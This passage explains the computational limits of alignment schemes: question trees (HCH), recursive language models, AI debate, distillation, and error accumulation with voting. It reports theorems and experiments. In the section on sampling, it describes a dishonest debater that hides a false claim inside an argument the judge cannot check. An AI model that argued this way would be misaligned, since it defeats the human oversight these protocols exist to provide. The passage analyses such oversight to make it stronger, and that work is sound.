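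The second proof is closer to the formula tree. Each context contains one position in a game-like computation. The model asks about the two positions that can follow, then combines the answers with "or" if the first player is to move and "and" if the second is. In the formula game, every move fixes a variable, so the game ends after *n* moves and polynomial depth is enough. Other games can last for exponentially many moves even though every position fits on a small board, so following them to the end requires exponential depth. In this setting, PSPACE corresponds to polynomial depth and EXP to exponential depth.

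### Why one level of recursion can reach PSPACE

With *D* = 1, or depth 0, a polynomial context limits the model to P. When *D* is a constant of at least 2, Yang and colleagues prove that

SPACE(S) ⊆ RM(O(S), O(1)).

For polynomial *S* this is PSPACE. This is compatible with the earlier result that constant depth gives only P, because the root in HCH has less time. The root worker there has polynomial time, so she can ask only polynomially many subquestions. In Yang and colleagues' model, the root context has limited length but no limit on the total number of tokens it generates, so it can generate subquestions one after another for exponential time.

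To run a long computation without filling its context, the root must delete its earlier subquestions. The context below the root runs the machine step by step. When that context has little room left, it summarizes the machine's state and tape and returns the summary as the beginning of a new subquestion. The root only completes the request, which opens a fresh context containing the summary and removes the request's text from the root. If a summary takes at most 40 tokens, a 121-token context can hold it, a separator and a record of 80 further steps. A million-step run then takes 12,500 of these contexts in succession, with at most two contexts open at once.

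This tree is a relay like that of Ought's volunteer programmers, except that the notes contain everything the next worker needs. A single model could get the same result by repeatedly summarising its own context and deleting the rest. Yang and colleagues prove that no method that stays within one context can do better, so in their theory one level of recursion has no advantage over good summaries.

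The construction also depends on whether the software keeps the text of each subquestion in the parent's context. Yang and colleagues note that the proof needs a caveat if it does. With thousands of subquestions, the stored text would soon fill the root context.

A limit on *T* removes the extra power, because if the model can write only polynomially many tokens in total, an ordinary algorithm can reproduce the whole run in polynomial time. The problem is then in P, whatever the depth.

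### Matching upper bounds

Yang and colleagues also prove that such systems can't solve problems outside these classes. These upper bounds also hold when a program around the language model edits prompts, uses tools, calls several models and decides when to start a subtask, as long as each call stores at most *L* symbols and the models and tools need at most exponential time in *L* and memory proportional to *L*.

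Even with no depth limit, there are only 2^O(*L*) different questions of length up to *L*. An algorithm can list them all in a table with blank answers. It then goes through the table repeatedly, simulating the worker for each question and looking up the answers to subquestions in the table. Whenever a worker has all the answers she needs, the algorithm fills in hers. Each entry changes at most once, so the process ends within 2^O(*L*) passes, and the total time is exponential in *L*. Weak HCH therefore can't get beyond EXP when all its questions have polynomial length.

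At constant depth, the algorithm can follow one path at a time, as it did for HCH. It stores a constant number of contexts, so memory proportional to *L* is enough. At polynomial depth, the same method needs polynomial memory. For recursive models with polynomial contexts and no limit on total tokens, any depth limit from 1 up to a polynomial therefore gives the same class, PSPACE. Reaching EXP requires more than polynomial depth, unless PSPACE equals EXP.

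These results don't help with a text that is longer than the context, because the theorems assume that *S* is at least the length of the input. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten the text a call has to process. An experiment on novels or large document collections needs another way to get the relevant passage into a worker's context.

### Tests on SAT and Go

Yang and colleagues also trained two recursive models. For SAT, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to work like the formula tree with only ∃ quantifiers. Each context contained the original puzzle and the values chosen so far. The model tried "true" for one more variable in a subquestion, and tried "false" if the answer was no. They trained it on easy and medium puzzles, then tested it on 100 new ones at each of three difficulty levels.

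| Model | Easy, % correct | Medium, % correct | Hard, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Best result of four larger models | 88.0 | 64.8 | 52.9 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The hard puzzles had more conditions than any in training, so 64 per cent suggests that the model had learned some of the search procedure. But the larger models only received prompts, while the recursive model had trained on worked solutions. No model in this comparison had the same training but no recursion, so the gain may come partly from the worked solutions.

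The Go experiment has that control. Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a tiny network on the same proofs of which player wins from a given position on a 4×4 board. The first copy wrote each proof as a single text, the second worked in a single context but replaced finished parts with their results, and the third used recursive calls.

| Measure | Single text | Single context with deletions | Recursive calls |
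|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof correct, similar lengths, % | 73.4 | 71.0 | 91.8 |
| Whole proof correct, longer than in training, % | 1.0 | 5.6 | 38.5 |
| Correct winner, % | 96.9 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Correct winner with a valid proof, % | 81.6 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Largest context, tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three networks nearly always named the right winner, but the one that wrote a single text often did so without a valid proof. In the two rows for whole proofs, the networks predicted each token after seeing the correct preceding text, so those figures don't include the effect of a network's own earlier mistakes. Recursion kept each context short but produced more text overall. The longer proofs averaged 9,876 tokens over 316 contexts in recursive form and 6,956 tokens as a single text.

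These results support the idea that a model can learn a long search more easily when it is split into small pieces. They don't test the theorems about depth, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare different depth limits and a 4×4 board has a fixed size.

### Depth limits and complexity classes

The table assumes that no worker or model makes errors, that all questions and contexts have polynomial length, not counting text behind pointers, and that total calls are unlimited apart from any limit imposed by the workers' own time.

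| Depth limit | Workers and other assumptions | Problems the tree can solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One polynomial-time worker | P |
| Constant | Polynomial-time workers, polynomial branching | P |
| Proportional to log *n* | Polynomial-time workers, fixed branching | P |
| Polynomial | Polynomial-time workers, plain text | PSPACE |
| Polynomial | Polynomial-time workers, pointers | EXP |
| None | Polynomial-time workers, plain text (weak HCH) | EXP |
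| None | Polynomial-time workers, pointers (strong HCH) | Every decidable problem |
| 0 | Recursive model, one context that it can't clear | P |
| From 1 to any polynomial | Recursive model, no limit on total tokens | PSPACE |
| None | Recursive model, no limit on total tokens | EXP |

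## What a limit on total calls allows, and how debate and training get around it

A depth limit still lets the number of calls grow exponentially, and every class above P in the last table depends on that. Suppose the whole tree may use at most *p*(*n*) calls, where *p* is a polynomial, and each call takes a worker at most *q*(*n*) steps. A single algorithm can make all the calls one after another, writing down each answer as it arrives. Apart from some bookkeeping, it needs

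p(n) × q(n)

steps. The product of two polynomials is a polynomial, so the tree solves only problems in P, which one polynomial-time worker could solve alone.

Depth doesn't matter here. A chain of *n*² workers and a root with *n*² − 1 subquestions both stay in P. Pointers don't help either, because each call adds only a polynomial amount of text, so the algorithm can store everything the workers write and look up a piece whenever a worker opens a pointer. With a polynomial limit on total calls, strong HCH can solve only the problems in P, instead of every decidable problem.

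A tree therefore needs more than polynomially many calls to solve every problem in EXP. The same is true for PSPACE, unless PSPACE equals P. In the formula tree from the last section, a formula with 20 variables produces up to 2,097,151 questions, and each further variable doubles that maximum and adds one.

### What a real call budget buys

At 90 seconds a call, one person would need about six years without a break to complete the tree for 20 variables. At one cent a call, a language model would cost about $21,000 for the same tree and about $22 billion for a formula with 40 variables. Eight people can make 320 calls in an hour-long session, which is enough for seven variables, and a million calls are enough for 18. If each worker can check ten variables alone, those limits rise to 17 and 28, but doubling the budget still adds only one variable.

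An experiment with a real budget therefore can't show that decomposition reaches PSPACE. It can show that a tree with 320 calls answers questions that one worker with one call can't, which is a gain of at most 320 times the labour. That may be all the experimenter wants, since many useful tasks need a few hundred hours of work rather than an exponential search.

The collapse to P implies that an ideal worker with as much time as the whole tree would do just as well, so an experimenter can compare the tree with one person who has the same total time, which is about 80 minutes for a tree of 53 calls at 90 seconds each. If the person does much better, splitting the question has lost something. This comparison isn't available when no single worker could read all the material. The tree's advantage then comes from the limit on how much one worker can read, which the argument about P leaves out.

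### Tree size as a resource

The argument assumes that workers have to find the right subquestions themselves. A tree can do more with a polynomial number of calls if workers don't have to search for the right choices. Complexity theorists have studied this case since Walter Ruzzo's 1980 paper *Tree-size bounded alternation*.

Ruzzo worked with alternating Turing machines, which can branch in two ways. At an existential step, the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, as when a worker removes an ∃. At a universal step, it accepts only if every continuation accepts, as with ∀. An accepting tree is a proof that the machine accepts. It contains one successful continuation for each existential step and every continuation for each universal step, and all its branches end in acceptance. The tree size is the number of nodes in the smallest such tree. *Hypertree Decompositions and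 Tractable Queries* says that a machine keeps within a size limit if every input with the answer "yes" has at least one accepting tree within that limit.

The three-variable formula from the last section, ∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z), has a question tree of 15 questions. Its accepting tree needs only six: the root, the case where *x* is true, the two values of *y*, and one suitable *z* for each. With 20 variables whose quantifiers alternate, starting with ∃, the full tree has 2,097,151 nodes and an accepting tree has 3,070. If all 20 quantifiers are ∃, an accepting tree has only 21 nodes, because each variable needs only one suitable value.

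Iwata, Kasai and Moriya showed in *Relations among simultaneous complexity classes of nondeterministic and alternating Turing machines* that limits on tree size and memory roughly correspond to limits on time and memory for a nondeterministic machine, which can make lucky guesses but has no universal steps. The nondeterministic machine walks through the accepting tree and guesses how to continue at each existential step. At a universal step, according to *On space efficiency of algorithms working on structural decompositions of graphs* (2015), it follows one possibility and keeps a record on a stack so that it can come back for the next. *On the Complexity of Problems on Tree-structured Graphs* (2022) uses the same kind of simulation and bounds its running time by the number of nodes in the tree.

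This gives three classes for an alternating machine with polynomial memory, depending on what else is limited:

| Limit on the accepting tree | Problems the machine can solve |
|---|---|
| Polynomial number of nodes | NP |
| Polynomial depth | PSPACE |
| None | EXP |

The first row follows because the whole accepting tree can serve as a proof of a "yes" answer, and a polynomial-time algorithm can check it node by node. The other two rows are standard results, and they match the classes for weak HCH with polynomial depth and with no depth limit. The first row doesn't match, since a question tree with polynomially many calls can solve only problems in P. The difference between P and NP is the computation needed to find the right choice at each ∃.

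Ruzzo's best-known theorem concerns machines with much less memory. Machines with only logarithmic memory, enough to store a few positions in the input, and accepting trees of polynomial size solve exactly the problems in LOGCFL. This is the class of problems that a logarithmic-memory algorithm can translate into the question of whether a string follows the rules of some context-free grammar, such as the grammar for balanced brackets.

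For example, suppose the root worker has to decide whether characters 1 to 6 of the string (()()) are balanced. She sees that the outer two are a matching pair and asks whether characters 2 to 5 are balanced. The next worker splits these into 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, each of which is "()". The tree has four questions. In general, a balanced string of *n* characters needs fewer than *n* questions, and each question consists of two positions. A worker could help check a string of a million characters while remembering little more than two seven-digit numbers, if she could look up any character.

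Without a limit on tree size, logarithmic memory is enough for all of P. Hecher and Lanzinger (2025), in *From Alternation to FPRAS*, explain that the size limit is meant to give something between plain guessing and full alternation. They also note that LOGCFL can be defined equivalently by circuits with polynomially many gates but only logarithmic depth, so a tree with few nodes doesn't have to be deep. *On the Complexity of Problems on Tree-structured Graphs* relies on a similar fact, that any tree with *n* nodes can be cut into pieces arranged in about log *n* levels. A worker can guess what happens at a point in the middle of a long branch and ask others to check both parts.

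All of this depends on good guesses. A real worker may try several splits of a longer string of brackets before she finds one that works, and the wrong attempts count towards the limit on calls. Caching (saving answers for reuse) helps with brackets because there are only about *n*²/2 pairs of positions to ask about, but it does little for the formula tree, where each question fixes a different set of values.

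### One path chosen by two debaters

In debate, two AI systems search through the options instead of the human. The systems, usually called Alice and Bob, give their answers and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. In the holiday example from Irving and colleagues, Alice names a destination and Bob tries to name a better one. Alice can win only by naming the best destination, because Bob will beat any other. The judge makes one comparison, whereas the question tree for 1,024 destinations used 2,047 questions.

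In the three-variable formula, Alice claims that the formula is true and Bob claims that it is false. Alice chooses *x* and *z*, because their quantifier is ∃, and Bob chooses *y*. A debate has three moves:

1. Alice sets *x* to true.
2. Bob sets *y* to true, which is his best hope, because Alice now has only one good reply.
3. Alice sets *z* to true.

The judge puts these values into the formula, finds that both conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner. The judge has checked one of the eight last-level questions. If Alice had begun by setting *x* to false, Bob would have set *y* to false and won. When both sides play as well as possible, the result at the leaf they reach matches the answer at the root of the full tree.

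The accepting tree had to include both values of *y* because nobody had picked the one more likely to cause trouble. In a debate, Bob picks that value, so only a single path is needed. With 20 variables, the question tree has 2,097,151 positions, the accepting tree has 3,070, and the debate has 21, of which the judge checks only the last.

Irving and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer. This follows directly because every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula in which ∃ and ∀ alternate. Alice chooses values for the ∃ variables, Bob chooses values for the ∀ variables, and the judge evaluates the resulting formula.

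Debate can also handle questions that don't look like formulas, such as how many primes there are below 1,024. Alice says 173, which is one too many, and must also give a count for the lower half. Her counts for the two halves have to add up to 173, but the true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half the same way, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge does some additions and tests whether that one number is prime, while the question tree needed 1,024 such tests.

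### Rounds and the polynomial hierarchy

If the number of moves is fixed in advance, debate reaches less than PSPACE. The classes it reaches form the polynomial hierarchy, which Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 10*, defines by counting alternations between ∃ and ∀. A problem is in the second level, written Σ₂P, if the answer is "yes" exactly when

there is a *u* such that for every *v*, M(x, u, v) accepts.

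Here M is a polynomial-time algorithm, *x* is the input, and *u* and *v* are strings of polynomial length. Level *k* has *k* alternating quantifiers, starting with ∃. In a matching series of classes, the quantifiers start with ∀.

In a debate, M is the judge, *u* is Alice's statement and *v* is Bob's reply. Each move adds one quantifier, so a debate with *k* moves solves the problems on level *k*.

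| Moves | When Alice can win | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge accepts the claim unaided | P |
| 1 | Some statement convinces the judge | NP |
| 2 | Some statement convinces the judge whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| Any fixed *k* | The same, with *k* alternating moves | Σ*ₖ*P |
| Polynomial in *n* | The same, with more moves for longer questions | PSPACE |

A move can be a long message, so Alice can set twenty variables at once if no ∀ comes between them. Only a change of speaker raises the level. For the same reason, a debate over whether a logical formula is as short as possible needs only two moves. Bob offers a shorter formula that he says is equivalent, Alice answers with an assignment on which the two differ, and the judge evaluates both formulas on it. The question tree for this problem needed exponentially many subquestions at each of its two levels.

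Nobody has proved that extra rounds of debate help. Bun notes that if P equals NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy collapses to P. A debate with any fixed number of moves could then solve only problems the judge could already solve alone.

### What the debaters have to know

The debaters have to do the work that the judge avoids. When Alice sets *x* to true, she has to know that she can answer every later choice of Bob's, and deciding this is as hard as solving the rest of the formula. Irving and colleagues allow the debaters unlimited computing power and say that their comparison with complexity classes is only an analogy, since they don't expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. Their point is that the human's judgement need not be what limits the system.

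Debate therefore needs far fewer human calls, but the debaters must be trained to argue well. The hope is that systems can learn to do this by competing with copies of themselves, as programs did for Go. The judge is like an amateur Go player who can count the score, and so can tell which of two professionals won without being able to evaluate their moves. Once trained, the system can answer a new question without holding a debate.

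HCH has a harder task than debate in one respect, because its workers have to find a good way of splitting the question themselves, in the same fifteen minutes they have for everything else. In debate, a good split only has to exist, since the debaters are supposed to find it.

### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge could still have far too much to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge needs to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge must read to decide correctly. The debate itself can be any length.

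For any problem that a circuit of size *s* can solve, they prove that the judge has to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. A circuit here is a network of *s* gates, each of which combines two values by a simple rule such as "and" or "or". Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate where, according to him, her output doesn't follow from the two values going in. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, then Alice's value for the gate and for its two inputs. If the values fit the rule, Alice wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination. For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

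Alternatively, Alice and Bob can follow a path through the circuit, taking turns to choose which input of the current gate to look at next. The judge then reads one bit per level and one more at the end. This is better for shallow circuits, but for a circuit of depth 1,000 with a million gates, the judge would read 1,001 bits this way and 23 with cross-examination.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to PSPACE by applying cross-examination to the judge. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the computation the judge would perform on the transcript, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge checks that step. The judge's computation has polynomial size, and the logarithm of a polynomial is proportional to log *n*, so O(log *n*) bits are enough.

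They also prove the converse, so O(log *n*) bits give exactly the class PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the input's length but not its contents. A judge who reads only *a* log₂ *n* bits can reach fewer than *n*^*a* different positions over all possible debates. The debaters can leave out the rounds she never reads, and the hint is a polynomial-length table that records what she does in every case.

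No judge can do much better. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^*ℓ* − 1 positions across all possible runs. So if the answer depends on all of a million input bits, she has to read at least 20 of them. If it depends on all *n* input bits, even a judge who chooses positions at random and may be wrong a third of the time has to read at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits.

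Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input requires only about 20 readings, however complex the problem. The order of magnitude is right, but 20 is the lower bound, and the formula gives about 43 if the judge's computation takes *n*² gates. Proving that some problem in P needs even log₂(*n*) + 6 readings would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. It would show that the problem requires circuits with at least 8*n* gates, while the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

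These figures count only the judge's reading. Alice still has to write out every gate, and both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether logarithmic reading is enough when the debaters are limited too, and whether debates between real language models would behave this way.

Irving and colleagues had tested a much simpler form of limited reading on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a program that identified a digit from a few pixels, and two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The game was small enough for the agents to search through possible moves, which is far easier than finding the flaw in a long argument.

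### Sampling when Bob can't find the flaw

If Bob can't tell which of Alice's subclaims is false, he can't choose the right path. A dishonest Alice can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one that contains an error neither side can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol where Bob instead picks a subclaim at random. He can reject arguments in which one small error would change the conclusion.

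In an example from social science, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. She says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly better than one in four, of finding a false subclaim.

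If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support her, a single error would overturn the majority and Bob's chance would be only one in 50. The protocol lets him point out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

Fractional block sensitivity makes this precise for any way of combining subclaims. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. In the example, he gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If the total is at most *ρ* and Bob picks one subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

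The chosen subclaim becomes the new claim, and the debate continues to depth *d*, where a human judges the last claim directly. A false answer at the root is caught with probability of at least

1/ρ^d

in one run. Repeating the debate about *ρ*^*d* log *n* times makes it very unlikely that a false answer survives. With *ρ* = 4 and depth 3, the chance per run is at least 1 in 64, and 293 runs catch a false answer with a probability of 99 per cent. Each run uses one human judgement. The full tree, with 99 subclaims per claim, has 970,299 claims on its last level.

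Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same decomposition if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but can't examine how the human reaches them. If every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and the last-level claims are all different, a judge who is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time needs at least 0.98 × *ρ*^*d* judgements at depth *d*, which is 63 for *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3. The protocol is called instance-optimal because this bound applies to each problem, not just the worst one.

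The saving depends on arguments that still hold despite a few errors. When a conclusion needs every one of its *q* subclaims to be true, the sensitivity is *q*, and *ρ*^*d* is as large as the last level of the full tree. Mathematical proofs have this form, and so does the formula tree, where a worker who removes a ∀ needs a yes to both subquestions, so *ρ* has to be 2. The protocol does not give debaters with limited computing power a shortcut to solving PSPACE problems.

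To defend a true claim, Alice also has to answer every subclaim on her list correctly at every level, 297 of them in the example. The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same class of problems, because it holds for each individual question instead of on average.

### Training a model to replace a subtree

The remaining way to save calls is to train a model to give the answer a whole subtree would have given, which is the distillation step in iterated distillation and amplification. Suppose each worker asks two subquestions. The first model imitates one person working alone, which is a tree of depth 0. A person who calls that model twice forms a tree of depth 1, which the second model learns to imitate. The third model imitates a tree of depth 2.

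Each round adds a level to the tree that the model imitates, doubling the tree's size. Each training question still takes one call to a person and two to a model.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has estimated what it would take to imitate a binary tree of depth 99, which contains about 10^30 people. With perfect distillation, 99 rounds would be enough to approximate it, a number Shah considers quite reasonable. If each round used, say, 10,000 training questions, people would answer fewer than a million questions in total.

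Shah was replying to doubts that HCH could be superintelligent, given how hard it is to find good ways to split questions. People usually get better at this as they learn more about a subject, but workers in HCH start afresh each time. Shah answered that a tree of this size wouldn't need to reason like one person, because it could rely much more on brute force.

The estimate assumes that distillation is perfect or that its imperfections add little computation. Shah expected real distillation to multiply the number of rounds by a fairly small constant, perhaps 100, for a total of about 9,900. But the factor is constant only if later rounds are no harder to learn than earlier ones and errors don't build up as each model learns from the previous one. If every round needed twice as much training as the one before, the 99th would need 2^98 times as much as the first, and computation would again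 grow exponentially.

For some problems, a trained model probably can't replace the tree efficiently. A trained model is a fixed circuit, and if circuits of polynomial size could replace the formula tree for every number of variables, they could solve every problem in PSPACE, which theorists think is impossible. For the more familiar problem of counting the primes up to 2^*n*, the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes time of roughly 2^(*n*/2). A model that replaced the counting tree in one quick call would need a much faster method, and training on the tree's answers doesn't guarantee that such a method exists.

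Distillation can therefore save calls where the tree's answers follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as a person's habits of judgement or the kinds of argument that usually fail. For example, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the verdicts of a debate's judge, so that people need to judge only a small share of the debates. They suggest checking the model by showing the same debate to both the model and a person.

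## Allowing for worker errors as the tree grows

People and language models sometimes get even easy questions wrong, and a larger tree has more chances for this to happen. Suppose every call in a tree has to be right, and each goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. A tree of *N* calls then gives the right answer with probability

(1 − e)^N.

The table uses *e* = 2 per cent and the three-way trees from the Mosaic example, where a question with subquestions takes two calls. In the last two columns, three workers handle every call separately and a program takes the majority answer.

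| Depth | Calls | Right answer, % | Calls with three votes | Right answer with three votes, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 71 | 51 | 98 |
| 3 | 53 | 34 | 159 | 94 |
| 4 | 161 | 4 | 483 | 83 |

At this error rate, a tree without voting is more likely to be wrong than right once it has more than 34 calls. A tree of 53 calls would be right 90 per cent of the time only if workers made no more than about one mistake in 500 calls.

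A majority vote among three workers fails when at least two are wrong, which happens with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³, or 0.12 per cent here. This assumes that wrong workers always give the same wrong answer, so the true figure may be lower.

### Votes or another level

A limit of 64 calls allows a tree of depth 3 without voting or depth 2 with voting. The shallower tree is right far more often if its workers are as reliable as those in the deeper tree. Asking the third worker only when the first two disagree lowers the average to about 2.04 calls per vote, but a depth-3 tree with voting would still need 108 calls on average.

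Workers on the last level of the shallower tree have a harder job, because nine of them share the material instead of 27. If reading three times as much gives a worker three chances to make a mistake, her error rate rises to 5.9 per cent, and the shallower tree with voting is still right 91 per cent of the time. Her error rate would have to reach about 21 per cent before the deeper tree without voting did as well.

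Workers who vote on the same piece of text can all miss the same evidence if the piece is too long to finish. For example, if a 5,000-character film review is divided among nine workers who can each read only 400 characters, some of the review goes unread. Giving each piece to three workers doesn't help if all three read the same 400 characters. Votes therefore can't replace a level of the tree that is needed to keep pieces within the reading limit.

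Where the votes take place also matters. Running the whole 53-call tree three times takes as many calls as voting on each call, but a majority of the three final answers would be right only 27 per cent of the time if the wrong answers agreed. Voting on each call stops a mistake before other workers build on it. Ought turned to voting in 2019 for a similar reason. Even skilled participants misread things, and Ought didn't want the malicious expert to win because of one avoidable slip.

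### Mistakes that do no harm

The formula underestimates a tree's reliability when some calls don't affect the result. In the three-variable formula tree from the section on depth, a single wrong answer changes the root's answer at only five of the 15 questions. Errors in the branch with *x* false, for example, can't spoil the result, because the root needs only one yes and gets it from the other branch. With a 2 per cent error rate, this tree is right 91 per cent of the time, while the formula gives 74 per cent.

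Errors matter more in multiplication, because one wrong digit in any product makes the total wrong unless the parent notices. A parent who asks for 300 × 5,019 and gets 150,570 may see that the answer is ten times too small, but she is unlikely to question 1,507,500, which has two digits swapped. If parents caught and corrected half of all mistakes, the effective error rate would be 1 per cent and the 53-call tree would be right 59 per cent of the time.

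Missing evidence is harder to spot than an implausible number. Ought's judges accepted nine false claims about films, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that evidence was missing.

Programs can catch some mistakes with less computation. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that tests steps in symbolic mathematics as a language model writes them and sends the model back when one is wrong. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points on answers with detectable errors, and each check took about 25 milliseconds or less. The checker did not catch mistakes that the model made in ordinary prose.

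### Requiring every step to pass

In the film-review experiment, Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. Suppose judges fail a sound step 10 per cent of the time and pass a flawed one 40 per cent of the time, and each false claim has exactly one flawed step. A true claim with *k* steps passes with probability 0.9^*k*, and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.9^(*k*−1).

| Steps | True claims accepted, % | False claims accepted, % |
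|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 |
| 4 | 66 | 29 |
| 10 | 35 | 15 |
| 20 | 12 | 5 |

Adding steps reduces false acceptances, but only because the procedure rejects more claims, both true and false. A true claim is 2.25 times as likely to pass as a false one, regardless of the number of steps. More steps would improve this ratio if they made the flaw easier to see, or if a false claim needed several flawed steps to support it.

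Taking a majority of three judges on each step has the opposite effect. With 20 steps, it raises the share of true claims accepted from 12 to 57 per cent and the share of false claims accepted from 5 to 21 per cent.

Ought's data show the same trade-off when the threshold changes. If each step is scored by the 25th percentile of its judgments, a threshold of 25 would have rejected nine of the 25 false claims and only one of the 24 true ones. A threshold of 50 rejected 16 false claims but also 12 true ones. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and chose the quotations contributed to eight of those 12 rejections, and more votes from judges can't correct those mistakes.

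### Nested arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used GPT-3 in an early test of how errors accumulate. The model had to evaluate expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), working from the inside out. It first saw ten examples, either with every step written out or with only the answers. In a second test, each function used two values of the function below it, so the number of values to calculate roughly doubled with every level. Separate calls split these problems and combined the results.

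| Levels | Nested, step by step, % correct | Nested, direct answer, % correct | Branching, separate calls, % correct | Branching, direct answer, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Working in steps helped at every level, but accuracy fell below the 44 per cent at two levels of nesting and 29 per cent at three that would be expected if each level succeeded as often as the first. Much of the extra loss came from malformed output, often with unbalanced brackets, which rose from 4.5 to 46.25 per cent of responses as nesting deepened. If none of those responses was correct, accuracy among the rest was 69, 53 and 32 per cent at one, two and three levels, compared with the 69, 48 and 34 per cent expected if each level succeeded as often as the first.

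GPT-3 wrote all the steps of a nested problem in one call, so any earlier mistakes stayed in its context. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that on most tasks, models, including those trained to reason at length, are more likely to make errors after earlier mistakes. Errors within one context are therefore not independent. A fresh call avoids this problem unless the answer it receives contains the mistake.

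The branching test did use fresh calls, but its results may be too low. The sample prompt for combining answers gives f(5) as 5 but then uses the correct value, 44, in the calculation. Its other examples contain errors too. If the prompts in the test looked like this, GPT-3 learned from them to ignore the answers it received.

EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on word problems with five possible answers. It scored between 20.8 and 22.5 per cent, about the same as guessing, with or without worked steps. Writing out the steps didn't help because each step was too hard for GPT-3.

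### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined very small steps with voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves. At the time, the best models working alone solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

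A new call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, made each move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The calls form a chain, like Ought's relay of programmers.

For each move, a program collected votes until one answer was ahead by *k* = 3. If there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right one wins with probability

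1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^k).

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, as was typical in these tests, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one decision in a billion wrong, so the whole chain succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. With a lead of two, it would succeed about 35 per cent of the time, and with no voting it would make about 1,000 mistakes. In the actual run, every move was correct.

The same rule suits question trees. At *e* = 2 per cent, a lead of two makes the 53-call tree right 98 per cent of the time and takes about 110 calls on average. A majority of three takes nearly as many calls, even if the third worker is called only when the first two disagree, and makes the tree right 94 per cent of the time. Increasing the lead by one makes a wrong decision about 49 times less likely, which more than offsets the extra chances for error from adding three levels to a three-way tree. The lead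 a tree needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of its size.

Voting takes less computation when each call makes few moves. If a call made ten moves at once, two votes would match only if all ten moves did, and the expected computation rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose to about one in ten when answers passed roughly 700 tokens, often because the model had started contradicting itself. In preliminary tests that ran 10,000 moves twice, no move failed both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and discarding badly formatted answers made this less common.

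One move took 18 votes. The smallest disk was on the first peg, disk 13 was alone on the second, and the third held a stack from disk 14 at the bottom to disk 2 at the top. Some calls read the third stack from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct move eventually won, but voting would have failed if more than half of the calls had made the same mistake.

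This experiment tested execution rather than decomposition, because the researchers supplied the strategy and every move had one right answer. In a smaller test that did use a question tree, GPT-4.1-mini split each multiplication into two simpler problems, down to a fixed depth of 5, and further calls voted on the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers.

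### Steps that more votes can't fix

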